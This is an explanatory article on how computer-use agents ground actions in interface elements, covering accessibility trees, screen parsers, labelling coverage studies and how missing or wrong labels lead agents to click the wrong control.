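# Element grounding in computer-use agents: how wrong interface labels become wrong actions

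## How a computer-use agent reads a screen and acts on it

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its user interface, by clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. It needs no special connection to the software, so in principle it can operate any program with a graphical interface. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer models with this ability, and developers use them to fill in forms, test websites and compare prices across shops.

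Before an agent can press anything, it has to link its intended target to one element or one point on the screen. This step is called grounding. An element is one item on the screen, such as a button, text field, icon or link. An agent that has correctly decided to save a file, for example, still has to find the Save button among what may be hundreds of elements. Many agents get help from an interface map, a structured list or tree of the elements with their names, types, positions and groupings. If the map is wrong, the agent can reason correctly and still press the wrong element.

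### The agent loop

An agent looks at the screen, chooses an action, acts and looks again. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, a benchmark built around 369 tasks in real desktop software, put this loop into symbols. At step $t$ the computer is in a state $s_t$, which covers every open window and file. The agent receives an observation $o_t$, which shows only part of that state: a screenshot, a structured description of the controls, or both. It answers with an action $a_t$, for instance `click(300, 540)`, and the computer moves to a new state

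$$s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t)$$

where $T$ stands for whatever the software does in response. The agent then receives $o_{t+1}$, and the loop goes on until the agent outputs DONE, outputs FAIL or uses up its steps (15 in those experiments).

The function $T$ takes only a state and an action as inputs, so the agent's reason for the action does not affect the result. If two agents click at (300, 540) from the same starting state, one believing that Save is there and the other believing that Delete is there, the computer ends up in the same state.

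The model produces text, and a separate program, the executor, turns that text into a click or keystroke. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, which lets the company's Claude models work in web pages, the developer supplies and runs the executor. The model outputs a request for a left click on a target, the executor performs the click, and the result goes back to the model, often with a new screenshot or map.

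An agent does not always check the screen between actions. Claude can request several actions in a single turn, such as clicking a search box, typing a query and pressing Enter. The executor runs them in order and stops at the first failure. A click on the wrong button does not count as a failure, because the click itself went through. OpenAI recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write short scripts, which can contain loops and conditions, and check the screen after a short group of actions.

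### What an interface map contains

The *Snapshots* documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool, includes a map with this three-field line: `checkbox "Toggle Todo" [ref=e10]`. The role, `checkbox`, is the element's type. The label, "Toggle Todo", is the text that describes what the element is or does. The identifier, `e10`, is an arbitrary tag the agent can use to refer to the element later.

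A fuller map also records each element's value, bounding box and parent. The value is the element's current content. For example, a form field for someone's age might have the label "Age" and the value "42". The bounding box is the rectangle the element occupies on the screen, usually given as the position of its top left corner, its width and its height. The parent is the element that contains this one. Parent and child relations make up the hierarchy, which records which elements belong together. Playwright's format shows the hierarchy by indenting lines.

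Not every text map has every field. In Chromium, the open-source browser underneath Google Chrome, the definition of a node includes an identifier, role, name, value, parent, children and a pointer back to the corresponding part of the web page, but no bounding box. Playwright adds boxes only on request. So a text map can be complete and accurate without telling the agent where anything is on the screen. Whether that matters depends on how the agent has to specify its target.

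### Where the map comes from

For a web page, the rawest source is the document tree, often called the DOM, which the browser builds from the page's code. It contains everything, which makes the useful parts hard to find. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of running a commercial browser agent, describes a single text field, "Total Weight (kg)", whose code ran to more than 100 lines of nested containers and styling. A model would have had to find the label, control and error message among those lines.

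The accessibility tree described the same field in two lines, one for the heading and one for the text box. An accessibility tree is the interface map that a browser or operating system exposes to assistive software, such as the screen readers that read interfaces aloud to blind users. Windows, macOS and Linux each have their own programming interfaces for it, several of which W3C, the web standards body, lists in *Important Terms* (2014). AI agents started using the tree later. In *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents*, Ramineni, Saksena and colleagues (2026) complain that every agent framework has to write its own code for extracting the tree on each platform. They propose a common format but have not built or tested one.

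The accessibility tree has one root, and every node below it has one parent and an ordered list of children. Bay's *Full accessibility tree in Chrome DevTools* explains how Chrome derives it from the document tree. The browser keeps roughly the same structure, gives each node a role and often a name, and leaves out nodes that carry no meaning, such as a container used only for styling. In Bay's example, A contains X, and X contains C. If X has no meaning, Chrome's developer tools prune it, and C becomes a child of A. This is harmless if X was only decorative, but if X was the only node that grouped C with its neighbours, the tree no longer shows that grouping.

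Browsers also have to compute each element's label, or accessible name. An element has exactly one, but as the accessibility organisation WebAIM points out, many pieces of text could supply it: a visible label, a tooltip, the grey placeholder text in an empty field, or one of several hidden attributes written for screen readers. W3C's *Accessible Name and Description Computation 1.2* (2026) sets out how to pick one, so that different browsers pick the same name. A button with a word on it normally takes that word as its name, but an icon-only button has a name only if a developer wrote one in the code.

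Some screens have no useful accessibility tree. Google Sheets, Figma and Canva draw most of their interface as a picture inside the page, so the browser has no record of which parts of the picture are buttons. For these screens, an agent can use a screen parser, which is a model or pipeline that generates an interface map from a screenshot, such as Microsoft's OmniParser. Vardanyan's agent sends them to a separate vision model, which returns lines like `ref=5 "14 November"` with coordinates, and the main model uses those lines as if they had come from the accessibility tree. However, a screen parser estimates both the label and the position of an element, whereas a browser calculates the position from the layout it has drawn.

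### The invoice window

Suppose a window lists two invoices, one per row. Each row has two small icon-only buttons on the right, an arrow for Download and a bin for Delete. The table below shows a correct map of the window. Boxes give x, y, width and height in pixels, with the origin at the top left corner of the screen. The table omits the value column because none of these elements has a value.

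| Identifier | Role | Label | Bounding box | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | window | Invoices | 0, 0, 800, 600 | none |
| e2 | row | March invoice | 0, 100, 800, 40 | e1 |
| e3 | button | Download | 680, 108, 24, 24 | e2 |
| e4 | button | Delete | 720, 108, 24, 24 | e2 |
| e5 | row | April invoice | 0, 140, 800, 40 | e1 |
| e6 | button | Download | 680, 148, 24, 24 | e5 |
| e7 | button | Delete | 720, 148, 24, 24 | e5 |

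A user tells the agent to download the April invoice. The agent looks for "April invoice" and finds the row e5. It then looks among the children of e5 for a button labelled "Download", finds e6, and asks the executor to click it. The executor presses that button, whose centre is at (692, 160). The agent looks at the screen again, sees that the download has finished, and stops.

The label alone would not have identified the right button, because e3 is also a button labelled "Download". Only the parent distinguishes the two. The click also has little room for error. The button that deletes the April invoice is 40 pixels to the right of the correct point, and the button that downloads the March invoice is 40 pixels above it.

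### Three ways to name the target

In the trace above, the agent named its target by element identifier. The executor keeps a table that connects each identifier to an underlying node of the page, looks up e6 and acts on that node. This method doesn't depend on the button's position, so it still works after a layout change that would make a pair of coordinates wrong. It does depend on e6 still referring to the same element as when the agent read the map. Vardanyan gives the example of a "Cancel" button with the reference 10. The page redraws itself, and a "Delete" button now has the reference 10. In the invoice window, if a May invoice appeared at the top of the list and the executor renumbered everything from the top, e6 would become the Download button for March. Anthropic tells developers not to renumber references that the model may still hold, and warns that its own service cannot detect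 a stale one. In Playwright, a reference is valid only until the page changes, and a stale one that no longer matches the current map produces an error message, which is better than acting on the wrong element.

Set-of-mark prompting puts numbered marks on a screenshot so that a model can choose a place by naming its mark. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* because GPT-4V could describe a picture well but struggled to give the coordinates of anything in it. They used segmentation software to divide an image into regions $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and printed a distinct mark $m_k$ on each region $r_k$. The model named a mark, and a lookup from $m_k$ to $r_k$ recovered the place. In a computer-use agent, the executor finds the clickable elements, draws a numbered box around each and sends the marked screenshot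 to the model. If the four invoice buttons are numbered from 1 to 4, the right answer is 3.

Here the executor depends on the model having matched the number to the right element, and on each box enclosing what it seems to enclose. Yang and colleagues found that a number at the centre of a region could land on a neighbouring object, so they marked the smallest regions first, kept later marks out of those regions, and put each mark at the point farthest from its region's edges. If a mark would have covered its region, they moved it slightly outside. Vardanyan found that the method worked well on pages with a handful of buttons but was useless on a calendar with 24-pixel cells, where overlapping labels made the picture unreadable. The invoice buttons are also 24 pixels wide, and a number printed on the bin icon would hide the only visible sign that the button deletes something.

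With raw coordinates, the agent gives an x and a y, and the executor clicks there without looking anything up in a table. This works on anything with pixels, including remote desktops and drawn interfaces that no tree describes, and it is the only way to aim the mouse in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the version for whole desktops. But the click lands correctly only if the model located the element correctly, nothing has moved since the screenshot, and the model and executor use the same units. The units can easily differ, because developers often shrink a screenshot before sending it. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) warns that if the executor doesn't then scale the coordinates back up, every click is off. Anthropic's sample check for clicks tests only whether the point lies within the display, so it would not catch a click that lands on a Delete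 button by mistake.

Google's *Computer use*, the documentation for its Gemini models, includes a sample executor that clicks at the coordinates the model gives without checking them against the stated purpose of the action. Gemini gives coordinates on a grid from 0 to 1000 in each direction, and current versions attach a short text, the intent, that explains the step. For the April invoice, on a screen of 800 by 600 pixels, a correct call would have x = 865 and y = 267, with an intent such as "Download the April invoice". The executor prints the intent to a log, multiplies 865/1000 by 800 to get 692, converts y in the same way to get 160, and clicks. If the model had given x = 915 with the same intent, the executor would have printed the same text and clicked at 732, in the middle of the Delete button. A developer could add a check, but the executor would also need a correct map of the elements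 on the screen, because the coordinates and intent alone don't show which element is at that point.

Grounding deserves attention separately from the agent's general intelligence because a better plan does not help if the reference the agent uses to carry it out points to the wrong element.

### Four faults in a map

A missing label is the most obvious fault. Suppose e6 and e7 both appear in the map only as `button`. The agent can tell that the April row has two buttons, but not which one is the delete button. It may look at the screenshot or guess from the order. The agent can at least see that the labels are missing, whereas the other faults below leave a map that looks complete.

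If the map has wrong labels, for example with "Download" and "Delete" swapped in the April row, the agent reasons correctly from them and chooses e7 because it is labeled "Download". The executor then presses e7, which deletes the April invoice.

A wrong position can cause harm later, when the executor carries out the agent's choice. Suppose the labels and parents are correct but the map has swapped the bounding boxes of e6 and e7. The agent correctly chooses e6. If the executor acts on the node behind e6, the swap has no effect. If it calculates the click position from the recorded box, it clicks at (732, 160) and deletes the invoice.

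When the parent is wrong, each element has the correct name and position but is assigned to the wrong group. Suppose the map attaches e3 to the April row and e6 to the March row. The agent looks under "April invoice", presses the Download button it finds there, and gets the March invoice. No data is lost, but an agent that checks only whether a file was downloaded will report success.

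## Missing and wrong labels in descriptions supplied by software developers

An agent that reads an accessibility tree depends on work that developers did, or skipped, for blind users. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk et al., 2025), which describes a system that generates accessibility trees from screenshots, notes that macOS developers have to manually annotate the custom controls they build and keep the annotations up to date.

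An app without these descriptions looks the same to a sighted person and its buttons still work, so most users have no reason to complain. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, compared labelling with app store ratings in a large set of Android apps from 2017 and found almost no relation. Apps rated below 3.5 had descriptions on 19.38% of the elements that needed them, and apps rated above 4.5 had them on 17.61%.

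### Coverage in two Android datasets

Android developers use a field called the content description to name elements that show no text. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how often developers had filled it in, using two datasets that researchers use to train and test agents. Rico contains 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps, collected in 2017. AndroidControl, from 2024, records the accessibility tree and the person's action at each step as people carry out tasks on a phone. The study used about half of AndroidControl (7,623 tasks and 49,822 screens). The two sets together held 17,373,614 elements.

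Most elements don't need a content description. The study first dropped everything invisible or without area, which left about 9.7 million elements. It then applied a rule to each element $e$ with visible text $t(e)$:

$$\text{needs}(e) = \neg\,\text{exempt}(e) \land t(e) = \varnothing \land (\text{image}(e) \lor \text{interactive}(e))$$

The exempt elements are containers, which only hold other elements, and embedded web pages. An element is interactive if it responds to a tap or long press, or if it is a button or an input control. So an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either a picture or something the user can operate. If the invoice window were an Android app, all four icon buttons would need a description, but the words "April invoice" would not, because a screen reader can read them aloud.

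Coverage is the share of elements that have a description, among those that need one. To check the rule, the two researchers independently coded the same 300 elements by hand and agreed on the label status of 93.3% of them.

| Elements that need a description | Rico (2017) | AndroidControl (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Input controls | 2.20% | 27.21% |
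| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

Input controls, which include text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, are the least likely to have names in both datasets. Counting the grey hint text in an empty field as a name raises the share of named input controls in AndroidControl only to 30.99%. An agent filling in a form may therefore have to guess what a field is for, and a wrong guess can put a correct value in the wrong field.

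Some descriptions are present but useless. The study counted a description as a placeholder if it named only the type of control ("button"), repeated the element's internal identifier, or was a single character or a bare number. Placeholders made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. Treating them as missing lowers coverage to 15.92% in Rico and 56.15% in AndroidControl, so in AndroidControl, the newer dataset, empty fields are a far bigger problem than placeholders.

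The true gap is probably smaller than these figures imply. An accessibility tree doesn't record whether a picture is decorative, so the rule requires descriptions even for pictures that are. A screen reader can also sometimes take a name from an associated label or from the text of an element's children. The row for tappable graphics is the most useful for judging agents, because a graphic that responds to a tap is rarely just decorative. Even in that row, 37% of the elements in AndroidControl had no description.

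Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also warn against reading the table as seven years of progress, because the datasets differ in how their makers chose the apps and captured the screens, and in the version of Android. AndroidControl covers 833 apps picked to support task demonstrations, and these are probably better maintained than the thousands in Rico. The 39.5-point difference between the datasets stays between 29.6 and 40.2 points under every alternative rule the study tried, but it could exist even if no developer had improved anything.

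Under this rule, a button with a wrong description can still count as labelled. For example, if a developer copied the Download button and changed its icon to a bin but forgot to change its description, the study would count the new button as labelled. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often labels are fluent but wrong, like the one that led the agent in the invoice window to delete the April invoice.

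### The icons people touched

AndroidControl records a tap only as a pair of coordinates, so Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich identified each touched element by finding the deepest element in the tree that contained the point. If that element was not tappable, they used its nearest tappable ancestor. This gave them 26,205 touched elements to compare with about 3.6 million others on the same screens.

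Among tappable graphics without text, 69.96% of those people touched had a description, compared with about 61% of the rest, a difference of 9.0 points. About 5.5 points of this difference arose because the tasks led people to screens where a larger share of these graphics had descriptions. The other 3.5 points arose because, on a given screen, people were more likely to touch the graphics that had descriptions.

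The demonstrators probably did not need the descriptions, since tasks that began on a poorly described screen took them no more steps than other tasks. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that people may choose controls they can identify. Another possible explanation is that developers describe the most-used controls more carefully.

A benchmark built from these demonstrations asks an agent to find the same icons that people touched. For an agent that relies on descriptions, these icons are easier to find than the apps' icons overall. Suppose the agent picks the right icon 90% of the time when the icon has a description and 50% of the time when it doesn't. It would score 78% if 70% of its targets had descriptions, and 74.4% if 61% did. That 3.6-point difference would matter when comparing two agents with similar scores, but it would not make a poor agent look good.

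The benchmark has roughly the right mix of icons if users mostly want the common tasks in the demonstrations, but it is too easy, and the higher score is misleading, if they ask agents to do obscure ones, such as changing a setting three menus deep. The dataset doesn't show which tasks users give agents, and it contains no runs by agents. The advantage also doesn't appear in every comparison. Across all elements that need a description, people touched described ones slightly less often, though most of the untouched elements in that comparison were pictures that nobody could have tapped. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend that benchmarks report success separately for targets with and without a description, which would show directly how much an agent depends on descriptions.

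### Mac applications

Developers have more elements to describe on a desktop than on a phone. Muryn and colleagues found that a macOS screen has an average of 192 elements in a tree seven levels deep, compared with about 22 elements and three levels on a phone. They surveyed 452 randomly chosen Mac applications and the 99 most popular free ones. For each application, human reviewers overlaid the boxes from the accessibility tree on the screen and judged whether they matched it.

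An application had full metadata if every element was in the tree, had a correct box and belonged to a sensible group. It had partial metadata if some elements were in the tree but boxes were wrong or groups were missing. It had none if the tree was empty or contained only the window's close, minimise and maximise buttons.

| Applications | Full | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 popular | 36.4% | 45.9% | 17.7% |
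| 452 random | 29.4% | 37.8% | 32.7% |

The paper gives two inconsistent sets of figures for the random sample. Its introduction gives 33% full, 27% partial and 40% none, while its results table gives the figures above. The table's figures are better to use because they appear with the account of the survey. In both sets, about a third of the applications or fewer had a complete tree.

Even that result overstates how well applications are described, because the reviewers did not check the text of the labels. An application could still have counted as full if its buttons were all in the right place but had no names. Muryn and colleagues report that names, descriptions and values are frequently missing.

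They also describe four common defects. Invisible elements are in the tree but not on the screen. After the invoice program's "Delete this invoice?" pop-up closes, for instance, its OK button may stay in the tree, where an agent might still find it. Misclassified elements have the wrong role. If a developer builds a button out of a table cell and attaches the click behaviour separately, an agent looking for buttons in the April row finds none. Shifted elements have boxes that don't match their place on the screen, like the swapped boxes in the invoice window. Missing elements are visible on the screen but absent from the tree.

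More recent work on macOS still reports similar problems. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a way for agents to operate software through accessibility interfaces, reports controls that have a role but no name, and custom views that appear as one large container with nothing useful inside. It also found that some controls list an action that does not reliably work, a fault that an agent cannot detect by reading the interface description.

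### A partly labelled screen from the agent's side

*Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason* (Bishop, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what an agent receives when the accessibility tree is incomplete. The agent operated Android apps from text alone. A program converted the tree into an indented list of plain English descriptions. The line for a check box, for example, would include its text and whether it was checked.

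For one screen, the list identified a large picture and a small heart icon only as images, with no description of what either showed. An agent asked to mark the item as a favourite would have found no mention of a heart. The three icons in the phone's navigation bar were also listed only as images, although all three respond to a tap. A third of the list described elements that were not visible on the screen.

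Other screens failed in different ways:

- In a dialog for choosing the snooze length of an alarm, the radio buttons appeared as icons. The agent could not tell that they were options, or which one was selected.
- A graph that took up half a page appeared as a single embedded web view, with no sign that it was a graph.
- A row of tabs had the right text but a generic layout type, which gave no hint that anyone could tap them.
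- An advertisement filled the screen before the tree had caught up, and the agent received only the clock and a few notification icons.

The last example isn't a developer's omission, but the agent cannot easily tell the difference. It gets a short, tidy list in both cases.

Bishop and colleagues also gave the text to five volunteer experts in Android programming. Over 27 steps, they summarised the current screen correctly 77.8% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the language model, Google's PaLM 2. The difference was not statistically significant. The test was small, but it suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the descriptions rather than in the model's reading of them.

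To remedy this, the researchers had the model write down its best guess about what it could not observe directly before choosing an action: what its last action had actually done, which screen it was on, how much of the task it had completed, whether it had made a mistake and whether the task was finished. With the simplest style of prompting, the share of 135 tasks completed rose from 28.1% to 45.9%.

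That gain doesn't measure how much harm bad labels do, because both versions of the agent read the same flawed descriptions. Much of it may have come from stopping too early less often, which happened on 16.3% of tasks with the guesses and 68.9% without them. The guesses were also least accurate when the agent had made a mistake and most needed them. The model correctly identified the mistake only 25.9% of the time. PaLM 2 is an old model, and many current agents also see a screenshot, so these rates are weak evidence about agents in 2026. The examples of incomplete trees remain more relevant because they depend on the apps.

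### Form fields and buttons on the web

WebAIM runs an automated accessibility checker on the home pages of the top million websites every year. *From Blind Edits to Verified Repair* (Wanscher, Lorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the February 2026 scan found failures on 95.9% of them. The average page had 56.1 errors, up from 51 in 2025 according to WebAIM's *tolerating inaccessibility*.

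Those totals overstate the problem for an agent. More than half of the errors in the 2025 scan, 29.6 per page, were text with too little contrast, which makes no difference to software that reads the text from the tree. Missing labels on form fields matter much more. Octahedroid's *How to Tackle Web Accessibility Requirements* gives the 2026 figures, and WebAIM (2025) gives those of the year before:

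| Home pages | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with an unlabelled form field | 48.2% | 51% |
| Form fields per page | 6.3 | 6.9 |
| Share of fields without a proper label | 34.2% | 33.1% |

The share of fields without a label fell slightly, but pages had more fields, so the number of unlabelled fields per page rose from about 2.2 to 2.3. An agent may still find a name for some of these fields, because WebAIM does not accept placeholder text as a proper label, but a browser may use it as the accessible name when nothing better exists.

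Button labels and image descriptions have similar problems. In the 2025 scan, 29.6% of home pages had at least one empty button, and 13.4% of existing image descriptions were questionable, such as a file name or the word "image". The scans cover only home pages, so they leave out most of the checkout and account settings pages where an agent's wrong click would harm the user.

### Labels in code written by AI

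AI now writes much of the code for new websites, and it could either close these gaps or add to them. According to Wanscher and colleagues, the 2026 WebAIM report lists AI-assisted coding as a likely contributor to that year's rise in errors. The timing is weak evidence for this, because the rise only returned the web to roughly where it was in 2024, when the scan found 56.8 errors per page and failures on 95.9% of pages.

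A better test is to compare human and AI code for the same site. *Human or LLM?* (2025) did this by having language models recreate existing websites and counting the accessibility violations in both versions. According to Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) in *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, earlier research found that language models write slightly more accessible code than people, but still with many violations. Most of that research looked at code fragments or single pages.

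Huq and colleagues had coding agents build 90 complete websites: 30 course catalogues, 30 meal planners and 30 travel journals. They used three agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, with four recent models. They ran three automated checkers at several points while a script worked through each site, since some controls appear only after a user opens a menu or starts a form.

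Of the 90 sites, 80 passed every functional test, but all 90 had accessibility violations. On 58 sites, the checkers found elements that failed the standard for names, roles and values, with an average of about 15 per affected site. The meal planners, which had the most forms, did worst. On 27 of the 30, some text fields or drop-down lists had no reliable name, and eight had buttons with no name at all. A working form from a current coding agent can therefore easily have fields that another agent would struggle to identify. There were no human-built versions for comparison, so these figures don't show whether AI does worse than people.

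The agents mentioned accessibility, often in connection with names, in 39 of the 81 runs with readable reasoning. But no agent ran an accessibility check in any of the 90 runs, although they spent about half of their actions on testing.

On 36 sites the checkers also found a label that did not match the visible text. One button showed the site's name, "EpochHistory, in context", while its accessible name was "Go to course catalog". The accessible name is arguably more helpful, because it describes what the button does. But an agent that reads the visible words in a screenshot and then searches the tree for them won't find them.

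Huq and colleagues gave the agents a Skill (a file of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work) on how to audit accessibility, then had them rebuild 24 of the sites. The average accessibility score rose from 88.06 to 92.13 out of 100, but the score for working features fell from 97.44 to 78.43. In several runs, the agents also wrote longer hidden labels that omitted the visible wording, which created new mismatches between the screen and the accessibility tree.

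## How models generate labels from pixels, and how often they err

When an app has no usable accessibility tree, a screen parser can still map the interface from a screenshot. The screenshot is often more accurate than the tree, because sighted users complain when a button is missing from the screen.

Apple built a parser of this kind for blind iPhone users. For *Screen Recognition* (Zhang, de Greef and colleagues, 2021), forty workers marked the visible elements on 77,637 screens from 4,068 apps. On 59% of the screens, at least one marked element had no match in the information the app gave to screen readers. Apple then trained a model on the marked screens to find such elements from pixels. *OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used a similar chain of models to make maps for agents.

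### The stages of a screen parser

A parser first detects elements by running an object detection model on the screenshot. The model outputs boxes, each with a confidence score. Lu and colleagues trained OmniParser's detector on about 67,000 screenshots of popular web pages. They took the training boxes from each page's document tree, which records where the clickable elements are, so nobody had to draw them by hand.

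Detectors often output several boxes for one element, so the parser deletes near-duplicates. It also deletes boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. The parser loses real elements if the threshold is too high and keeps boxes around things that aren't elements if it is too low. Zhang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each type of element.

Next, a separate text-recognition program finds printed words and transcribes them. OmniParser combines these text boxes with the detector's boxes and removes those that overlap by more than 90%. The text program doesn't identify which words are links, which caused one of the failures that Lu and colleagues describe. The task was to click the word "MORE", but the program had put a single box around a larger block of text containing it. OmniParser clicks the centre of a box, and this box's centre was outside the link.

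The parser also assigns roles. In Apple's system, the detector assigns them as it draws the boxes, choosing from 13 types, including separate types for selected and unselected checkboxes. Screen2AX, the macOS parser by Muryn and colleagues, reduces the 52 roles in Apple's desktop accessibility data to seven. It merges checkboxes and radio buttons into the button role because they are hard to tell apart in practice. An agent using its output can't tell from the role alone whether a click will start an action or only tick a box.

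A picture of an aeroplane might be a button or a decoration, so Zhang and colleagues trained another model to predict which icons respond to a tap. They accepted only its most confident predictions, because blind users found a false "button" more confusing than a missed one. At that setting, 90.0% of the icons it marked as clickable were clickable, but it found only 73.6% of the clickable icons. This is a sensible compromise for a person, who may try an unmarked icon anyway, but an agent that considers only elements marked as clickable would never try the other 26.4%.

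The last step is describing each element, which matters most for icons without text. Apple's system matched icons against a list of 38 common types and could not label the rest. OmniParser instead uses a captioner, a model that writes a short description of a picture. Lu and colleagues started with BLIP-2, which described what icons looked like. For example, it described the Photos icon as "an iphone app with an image of a flower". They had GPT-4o describe the likely function of 7,185 cropped images and trained the captioner on the results. It then described the same icon as a photo-sharing application.

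OmniParser's output is a flat list, whereas Screen2AX adds a final stage that arranges the elements into a hierarchy.

### Measuring boxes and roles

Researchers score a box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true one, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Delete button for the April invoice is 24 pixels wide and 24 high. Suppose a parser draws a box of the right size but 6 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 18 × 24 = 432 square pixels and together cover 720, so the IoU is 432 / 720 = 0.6. Most tests accept a box if its IoU is above 0.5.

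With this threshold, a click at the centre of an accepted box always lands on the true element. If the centre were outside the element, at least half of the box would be outside too, and the IoU couldn't exceed 0.5. Some rejected boxes would also work for clicking. When the box is 10 pixels too far to the right, the IoU drops to 0.41, but the centre is still on the button.

Precision is the share of the parser's boxes that match a real element, and recall is the share of real elements that the parser found. The invoice window has four buttons. If a parser reports five and three of them are real, its precision is 3/5 = 0.60 and its recall is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low:

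$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67$$

When a test scores roles as well as positions, a box in the right place with the wrong role counts as an error. Many papers also report mean average precision, which summarises precision across all confidence thresholds for each role and then averages over the roles.

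### How often the boxes and roles are right

Apple's detector reached a mean average precision of 71.3% at an IoU above 0.5. The figure rose to 75.4% when Zhang and colleagues required only that the centre of the box fall on the element. The detector scored above 90% on toggle switches but only 27.4% on selected checkboxes, which it often mistook for icons. An agent relying on such a detector might miss that a box is already ticked, and clicking the box would remove the tick.

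Desktop screens are harder. Screen2AX reached 46.6% on the same measure, though the two tests used different screenshots and different sets of roles. Muryn and colleagues trained its detector on screenshots of Mac applications, after correcting the applications' accessibility data by hand. The detector placed 65.4% of boxes correctly at an IoU above 0.5, compared with 37.8% for an older method that looks for visually distinct regions. The paper doesn't specify whether the 65.4% is a share of the boxes the detector drew, which would leave out missed elements, or of the elements on the screen.

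Scores fell when the role had to be right as well:

| Role in Screen2AX | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 48.6% | 57.5% | 52.7% |
| Link | 78.8% | 38.2% | 51.5% |
| Image | 57.4% | 24.1% | 33.9% |
| Disclosure triangle (opens or closes a list) | 71.4% | 21.3% | 32.8% |
| Text area | 36.3% | 16.2% | 22.4% |
| All | 49.1% | 43.4% | 43.8% |

The overall F1 is probably an average of the F1 scores for each role, with more weight on the common roles. The overall precision and recall would instead give an F1 of 46.1%.

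The detector did worst on text areas, missing about five in six or giving them the wrong role, which would be a serious problem for an agent filling in a form. Muryn and colleagues found that the detector struggled with unusual designs, such as those in Photoshop. They also blame inconsistent training data, in which one developer's box for a button might enclose only the word while another's includes the icon and padding.

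A newer parser, ScreenVLM, was trained on far more data. In *Moving Beyond Sparse Grounding with Complete Screen Parsing Supervision*, Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026) collected 771,000 screenshots of web pages with 21 million elements, each assigned one of 55 roles. They took the boxes from the pages' code and used a vision-language model to correct the roles and discard poor pages. ScreenVLM replaces the chain of separate models with one small model that generates the whole map from the screenshot.

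They scored the parser on page coverage, the IoU between the area covered by all its boxes and the area covered by all the true ones. A stricter version also requires the right role. The table shows both scores on web pages from their own collection and on GroundCUA, a set of screenshots from 87 desktop and other software platforms.

| Parser | Web pages | Web pages, right role | GroundCUA | GroundCUA, right role |
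|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniParser V2 | 0.270 | not reported | 0.361 | 0.049 |
| OmniParser V2, retrained on the new data | 0.503 | 0.141 | 0.398 | 0.061 |
| ScreenVLM | 0.606 | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.043 |

These are shares of area, so 0.197 doesn't mean that ScreenVLM gave one element in five the right role. Page coverage can also be high when the map is useless. Suppose a parser drew a single box around both buttons in the April row and nothing else. The box would cover 1,536 square pixels, of which the buttons would fill 1,152. Page coverage for those two buttons would be 0.75, even though the parser had failed to separate Download from Delete and the centre of its box was in the gap between them.

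Something similar seems to happen when ScreenVLM labels desktop screenshots. On those from ScreenSpot, a benchmark in which each task is to find one named element, its boxes covered 83.9% of the target elements' pixels. But only 22.2% of the targets had a box of their own that matched at an IoU threshold of 0.5, compared with 55.7% on web pages. Gurbuz and colleagues attribute the drop to training the model only on web pages.

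Retraining helped OmniParser V2 on both sets, which suggests that more complete training data would improve other parsers too. Its original score on web pages was probably low partly because Lu and colleagues designed the original detector to find things to click, while the new collection also counts containers such as cards and navigation bars.

### What the captioners see

Agents find controls much more often when they are given descriptions of them. Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, screenshots from ScreenSpot with numbered boxes. With an off-the-shelf detector and no descriptions, GPT-4V found 26.3% of the icons and other wordless controls on desktop screens. Adding the recognised text and icon descriptions raised this to 44.9%, and also switching to OmniParser's own detector raised it to 63.6%. The gain from descriptions may be inflated because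 the icons used to train the captioner came from ScreenSpot screenshots, so its training data included the kind of icons in the test, and probably many of the same ones.

Muryn and colleagues trained a captioner on 5,000 icons, mostly from phones, and compared it with OmniParser V2's captioner on macOS icons. Theirs was scored as correct on 76% of the icons and OmniParser V2's on 44%. GPT-4 wrote the reference captions for the test icons and judged whether each new caption meant the same thing, so both percentages measure agreement with GPT-4. A caption that repeated GPT-4's mistake counted as correct, and an accurate caption counted as an error if GPT-4 had misread the icon. The comparison between the two captioners is more trustworthy than either percentage because the references and judge were the same for both.

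Typical wrong descriptions include:

| Icon or control | Description | Captioner |
|---|---|---|
| Share | "go to home page" | Screen2AX |
| Data storage | "go to the previous" | Screen2AX |
| Create table | "go to app" | Screen2AX |
| Rubbish bin | a "T" symbol | OmniParser V2 |
| Show password | user profile or account settings | OmniParser V2 |
| More information (three dots) | "a loading or buffering indicator" | OmniParser |

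Muryn and colleagues suggest that their captioner failed on icons such as data storage and create table because these are rare or absent on phones. The error on the three dots has a different cause. Lu and colleagues point out that their captioner sees only the cropped icon, and three dots on their own can mean that something is loading. A person would use the dots' position on the screen to work out what they mean.

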